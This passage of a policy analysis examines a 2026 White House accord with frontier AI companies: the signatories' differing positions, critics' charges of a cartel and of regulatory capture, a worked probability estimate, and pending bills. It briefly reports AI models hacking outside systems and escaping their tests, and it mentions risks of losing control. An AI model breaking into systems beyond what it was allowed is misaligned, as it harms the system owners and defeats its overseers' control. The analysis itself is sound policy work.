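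The promise of an empowered internal team was also timely, though probably by coincidence. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails. These emails come much closer than the Hugging Face break-in alone to showing that OpenAI neglected a danger it knew about.

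### The signatories wanted different things

If companies steered the accord, it should resemble what they had been asking for. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies, all of which signed the accord except Microsoft. The comparison doesn't cover xAI or Nvidia.

| Company | Government power to block a release | Outside audits | State and federal law |
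|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Yes, with detailed rules to keep assessors independent, such as assigning them at random | Opposes federal preemption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal |
| OpenAI | Doesn't address it, but wants a federal centre to be the main testing body | Yes, and every state law should require them | State laws should be a bridge to a national standard |
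| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Yes, annually, at first on whether a company followed its own process | Takes no explicit position on preemption |
| Meta | No, it rejects review before release | Doesn't mention them | Stresses cooperation between AI companies and the US government |

The industry clearly had no single position that the accord could represent. Companies disagree most about whether a government should be able to stop a model's release, and the accord does not address that question.

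The commitment is closest to Google's position on audits, since under both, audits check whether a company's own procedures work. Google may have suggested this approach, but outside auditors and board committees are standard in corporate finance, and anyone with a business background might have copied them from there. Only a dated draft could show who proposed them.

Meta signed a promise of outside audits, which its policy statement had not mentioned. Perhaps the White House or the summer's incidents pressured it, or perhaps it expected the audits to be a small burden. Either way, the accord went beyond what Meta already wanted.

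Anthropic got much less than it had asked for. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could inspect the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to banking supervisors who work inside banks. A company might satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits once a year and checks some paperwork, so Amodei was being generous when he wrote in November that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry".

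The accord's largest gap is that it sets no limit on the pace of development, although industry leaders had already raised the subject. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. According to webindia123, the White House summit followed suggestions from technology executives that companies slow down or risk losing control.

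That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic controlled the agenda. Meta, which argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, had a reason to keep the subject out, and so did the administration. Six rivals may also have been unable to agree on anything stronger than audits.

The companies' positions on state law had changed since early 2025, when OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption. OpenAI now wanted states to lead on child safety, energy and education, but would still reserve national security and highly technical reviews for the federal government. This would let states legislate on several present harms but not on some of the hardest questions about frontier models.

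### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to go public that month, and its leaked prospectus gives another list of risks to compare with the accord. Basu cites a Reuters report that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". None of the 2024 company filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely mentioned dangerous capabilities.

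| Risk | Accord | Anthropic's prospectus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Models acting in unintended ways | Hacking or entering systems | Errors, misalignment or security exploits with real-world consequences |
| Harm from chatbots | Not mentioned | "Significant and unpredictable legal claims" |

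The prospectus warning is some evidence, though not very strong, that Anthropic means what it tells governments about catastrophe, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, since a company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving one out. The warning also makes the product sound powerful, so it may not put off buyers of technology shares.

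The row on chatbots is more useful. The company evidently regarded harm from its chatbots as a serious legal risk, so it did not leave the subject out of the accord through ignorance. Nor can it easily say that existing law had already dealt with the problem, because it told investors that it was unclear which laws applied. But the prospectus describes risks to one company's shareholders, while the accord came out of a meeting about models that had escaped their tests. The company may have been worried about chatbots and still not raised them at that meeting because it was about a different subject.

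Amodei's public list of risks was also broader than the accord. In September, two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and "serious economic disruption" as the main risks. The accord omits economic disruption, but his public statement counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to hide that risk.

### A first step, a substitute, a cartel or a distraction

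Several signatories presented the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters "this is a start", and Amodei used much the same words. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also calls the accord largely positive, but as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, with other questions about frontier AI still open. People who welcome the accord as a first step may therefore want quite different next steps. Amodei followed it in November with an outline for binding legislation. Meta rejects government review before release, so it would presumably want a more limited next step.

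Amodei's outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development overall. A company that signed the accord to escape legislation would be foolish to publish such a list two months later. However, Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, so part of the law would require competitors to copy its existing practice. A company trying to burden its rivals would also propose such a requirement.

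Others think the accord replaces a law. Görgen argues that self-regulation, once a bet by the companies, is now state policy. Alex Pascal, director of a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. The accord provides none of these. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials make such decisions in private without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. If those people now think the problem is being handled, the accord might weaken demand for a law, as voluntary environmental programmes did in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, but nobody has tested whether the accord has this effect.

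Smaller developers have a different worry. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published about two weeks before the accord, Aidan Gomez, the Canadian AI company's chief executive, accused the largest American companies of trying to form a cartel. He was objecting to Amodei's request, in his September plan, that companies coordinate their safety standards and limit the rate of progress. Amodei admitted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Gomez did not want an exception.

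His best example concerns bond ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms an official status and never published criteria for others to earn it. The companies whose bonds the firms graded paid them. Only those three firms still had the status 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. An accord under which developers choose their own auditors could plausibly go wrong in the same way.

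The cartel charge fits the accord's least noticed promise, that the signatories will meet regularly to write standards. But the standards do not bind Cohere, and the accord imposes no new costs on it, though it could suffer if customers began to demand the same audits or if Congress turned the standards into law. In The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), Gomez objects to leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley". Cohere competes with the signatories, so he would have commercial reasons to say so even if the group did the job well. Critics should be as sceptical of Cohere's motives as of Anthropic's.

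David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a similar accusation when Amodei published his proposals for a law in November, calling them regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). But he praised the accord's signatories for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks therefore objects to binding rules that big companies support but not to voluntary ones, while Gomez objects to big companies writing either kind.

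Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was about to sell shares. Slowing the whole industry may benefit the company in the lead. In his September essay, Amodei mentions that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, and replies that the company has tried to put prudence before profit. This reply does little to answer the accusation, because a company that was steering the agenda would say the same thing.

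The complaint about present harms comes mainly from people who were not at the White House. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI. The October letter had 84 signatories, most of them from outside the rich Western countries, who warned that competition in AI makes existing social and economic inequities worse. In a July letter, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies focused on the race between developers and on buying time to deal with emerging risks. The two groups seem to notice different dangers. But most of the employees were not at the White House either, and all four letters call for independent oversight, so concern about frontier models has not stopped people from agreeing on a remedy that could help with both kinds of danger.

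### The administration did not want a law

The White House had its own reasons for this kind of accord. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and describes the pact as a stopgap. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and left out the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

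Congress was not close to passing a law either. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The commitment therefore had little legislation to forestall, although the incidents might have led Congress to agree on a law if the companies and the president had offered the public nothing.

The order of events also suggests that government helped to set the agenda. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the White House discussed its framework for vetting frontier models with the companies on 4 August. That was more than a month before Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay. The accord does not include government review. The companies may have got it removed, or officials may have kept it in the separate framework.

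None of this rules out steering by the companies. They had lobbied in Washington for years, and some of them or their executives had spent large sums on elections. They could have helped create the administration's opposition to regulation and then benefited from it in September. An investigator would have to look for that influence well before the accord, perhaps in the records of the 2024 campaign and the first weeks of the new administration.

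### Five findings and three sets of numbers

We can weigh this evidence by testing the claim that at least one of the six companies pushed for the accord in order to make a binding federal law weaker or less likely. The best rival explanation is that the administration wanted a promise instead of a law, the incidents made that promise urgent, and the companies accepted what the administration offered.

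Someone might begin with odds of 1 to 2 that the claim is true rather than its rival, which is a 33% chance. Companies have a motive to avoid regulation and older industries have done this, but the White House held the meeting. The table multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each of five findings. All the numbers are illustrative. The middle column shows one reasonable reading, and the others show what a sceptic and a critic of the companies might choose.

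| Finding | Middle | Sceptic | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord has no penalties and gives no regulator a role | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| It came while most Americans wanted federal regulation | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| The administration opposed federal legislation | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The signatories accepted that a law might follow | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| At least one signatory rejected government review of releases | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
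| All five multiplied together | 0.86 | 0.18 | 6 |
| Final odds, starting from 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 3 |
| Chance that the claim is true | 30% | 8% | 75% |

The evidence barely changes the middle reader's mind. The sceptic and the critic start from the same odds but end with very different ones. They disagree only slightly about most of the evidence. The exception is the administration's opposition to a law, for which the critic's ratio is four times the sceptic's.

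If the rival explanation is right, the probability of the administration's opposition is close to 100%. The sceptic puts it at perhaps 25% if the claim is true, because a company has little need to organise a pledge against a law that the president would resist anyway. The critic replies that the opposition is equally likely under either explanation, because companies helped to persuade the administration in the first place. Adopting the sceptic's estimate for this finding alone would lower the critic's final figure from 75% to 43%, while adopting the critic's estimate would raise the sceptic's final figure from 8% to 26%.

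The calculation also wrongly treats the findings as independent. An administration that opposes regulation would prefer an accord without penalties, whatever the companies wanted. Once we count that opposition, the missing penalties add almost no evidence, so their ratio should be about 1. That lowers the critic's figure to 67% and the middle one to 26%. We also shouldn't count Zuckerberg and Amodei both calling the accord a start as two extra findings, because they said it on the same day about a text that already mentioned future laws.

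A dated draft would be stronger evidence than all five findings together. If officials had included penalties in a draft before they consulted the companies, and a company had asked them to remove those penalties, the sceptic would have to change position. The critic would have to change position if a draft from before the first meeting contained no penalties.

### A verdict on each accusation

Each verdict below is about whether a company tried to steer regulators as the accusation describes. There is no good evidence yet that the accord changed what any regulator worked on.

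| Accusation | Verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks hide present harms | Unlikely | A signatory asked officials to leave a present harm out of the accord, or cites the accord against a law on one |
| Voluntary standards replace law | Possible for some signatories, unlikely for Anthropic | Signatories cite the accord as a reason to reject a federal bill |
| Strict rules burden rivals | Very unlikely for the accord itself, possible for the laws that Anthropic proposes | Anthropic opposes exemptions for small developers, or accepts rules that cost it more than its rivals |
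| Innovation and national rivalry displace every risk | More likely than not for Meta, unlikely for Anthropic | Meta supports a mandatory safety rule that would delay its own models |

The accord's contents fit the accusation about present harms fairly well, but the incidents explain those contents at least as well. The companies' wider conduct does not fit the accusation. OpenAI wants states to lead on child safety, and Pielemeier and colleagues find that both OpenAI and Google favour approaches that cover additional risks. State legislators have kept working on chatbots and automated decisions, so the accord has not obviously displaced that work.

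The verdict on Meta rests mostly on evidence from outside the accord, including Meta's warnings about delay and the money it promised to its own political committees. Meta does not ignore safety entirely, since it offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. The administration also already believed in self-regulation, so it may not have needed persuading.

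### The bills that will test these verdicts

New evidence should come from Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals on frontier AI that members had put forward by early December 2026, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The signatories disagreed about whether the government should have this kind of power, so their responses to the bill should be informative. Anthropic has asked for the government to be able to block releases, so it should support something close to this. If it praises the bill's aim while its lobbyists ask for a narrower power, its September proposals will look much more like publicity. OpenAI has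 not said whether the government should be able to halt a release, and the bill may force it to take a position. We would learn little from opposition by Meta, since it already publicly rejects the idea.

The draft SAFE AI Act would be a harder test of sincerity. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic could accept easily because it has already let in evaluators of its own choosing. But it would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm others. Anthropic has already reported such incidents and now has public shareholders to answer to. Supporting that clause could cost Anthropic a lot of money, so a company mainly interested in its image would probably try to have it removed.

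Critics of the accord predicted that signatories would cite their voluntary audits as a reason to delay legislation. A signatory could instead ask Congress to make the audits compulsory and the results public, which would follow the accord's suggestion that the steps might one day become law.
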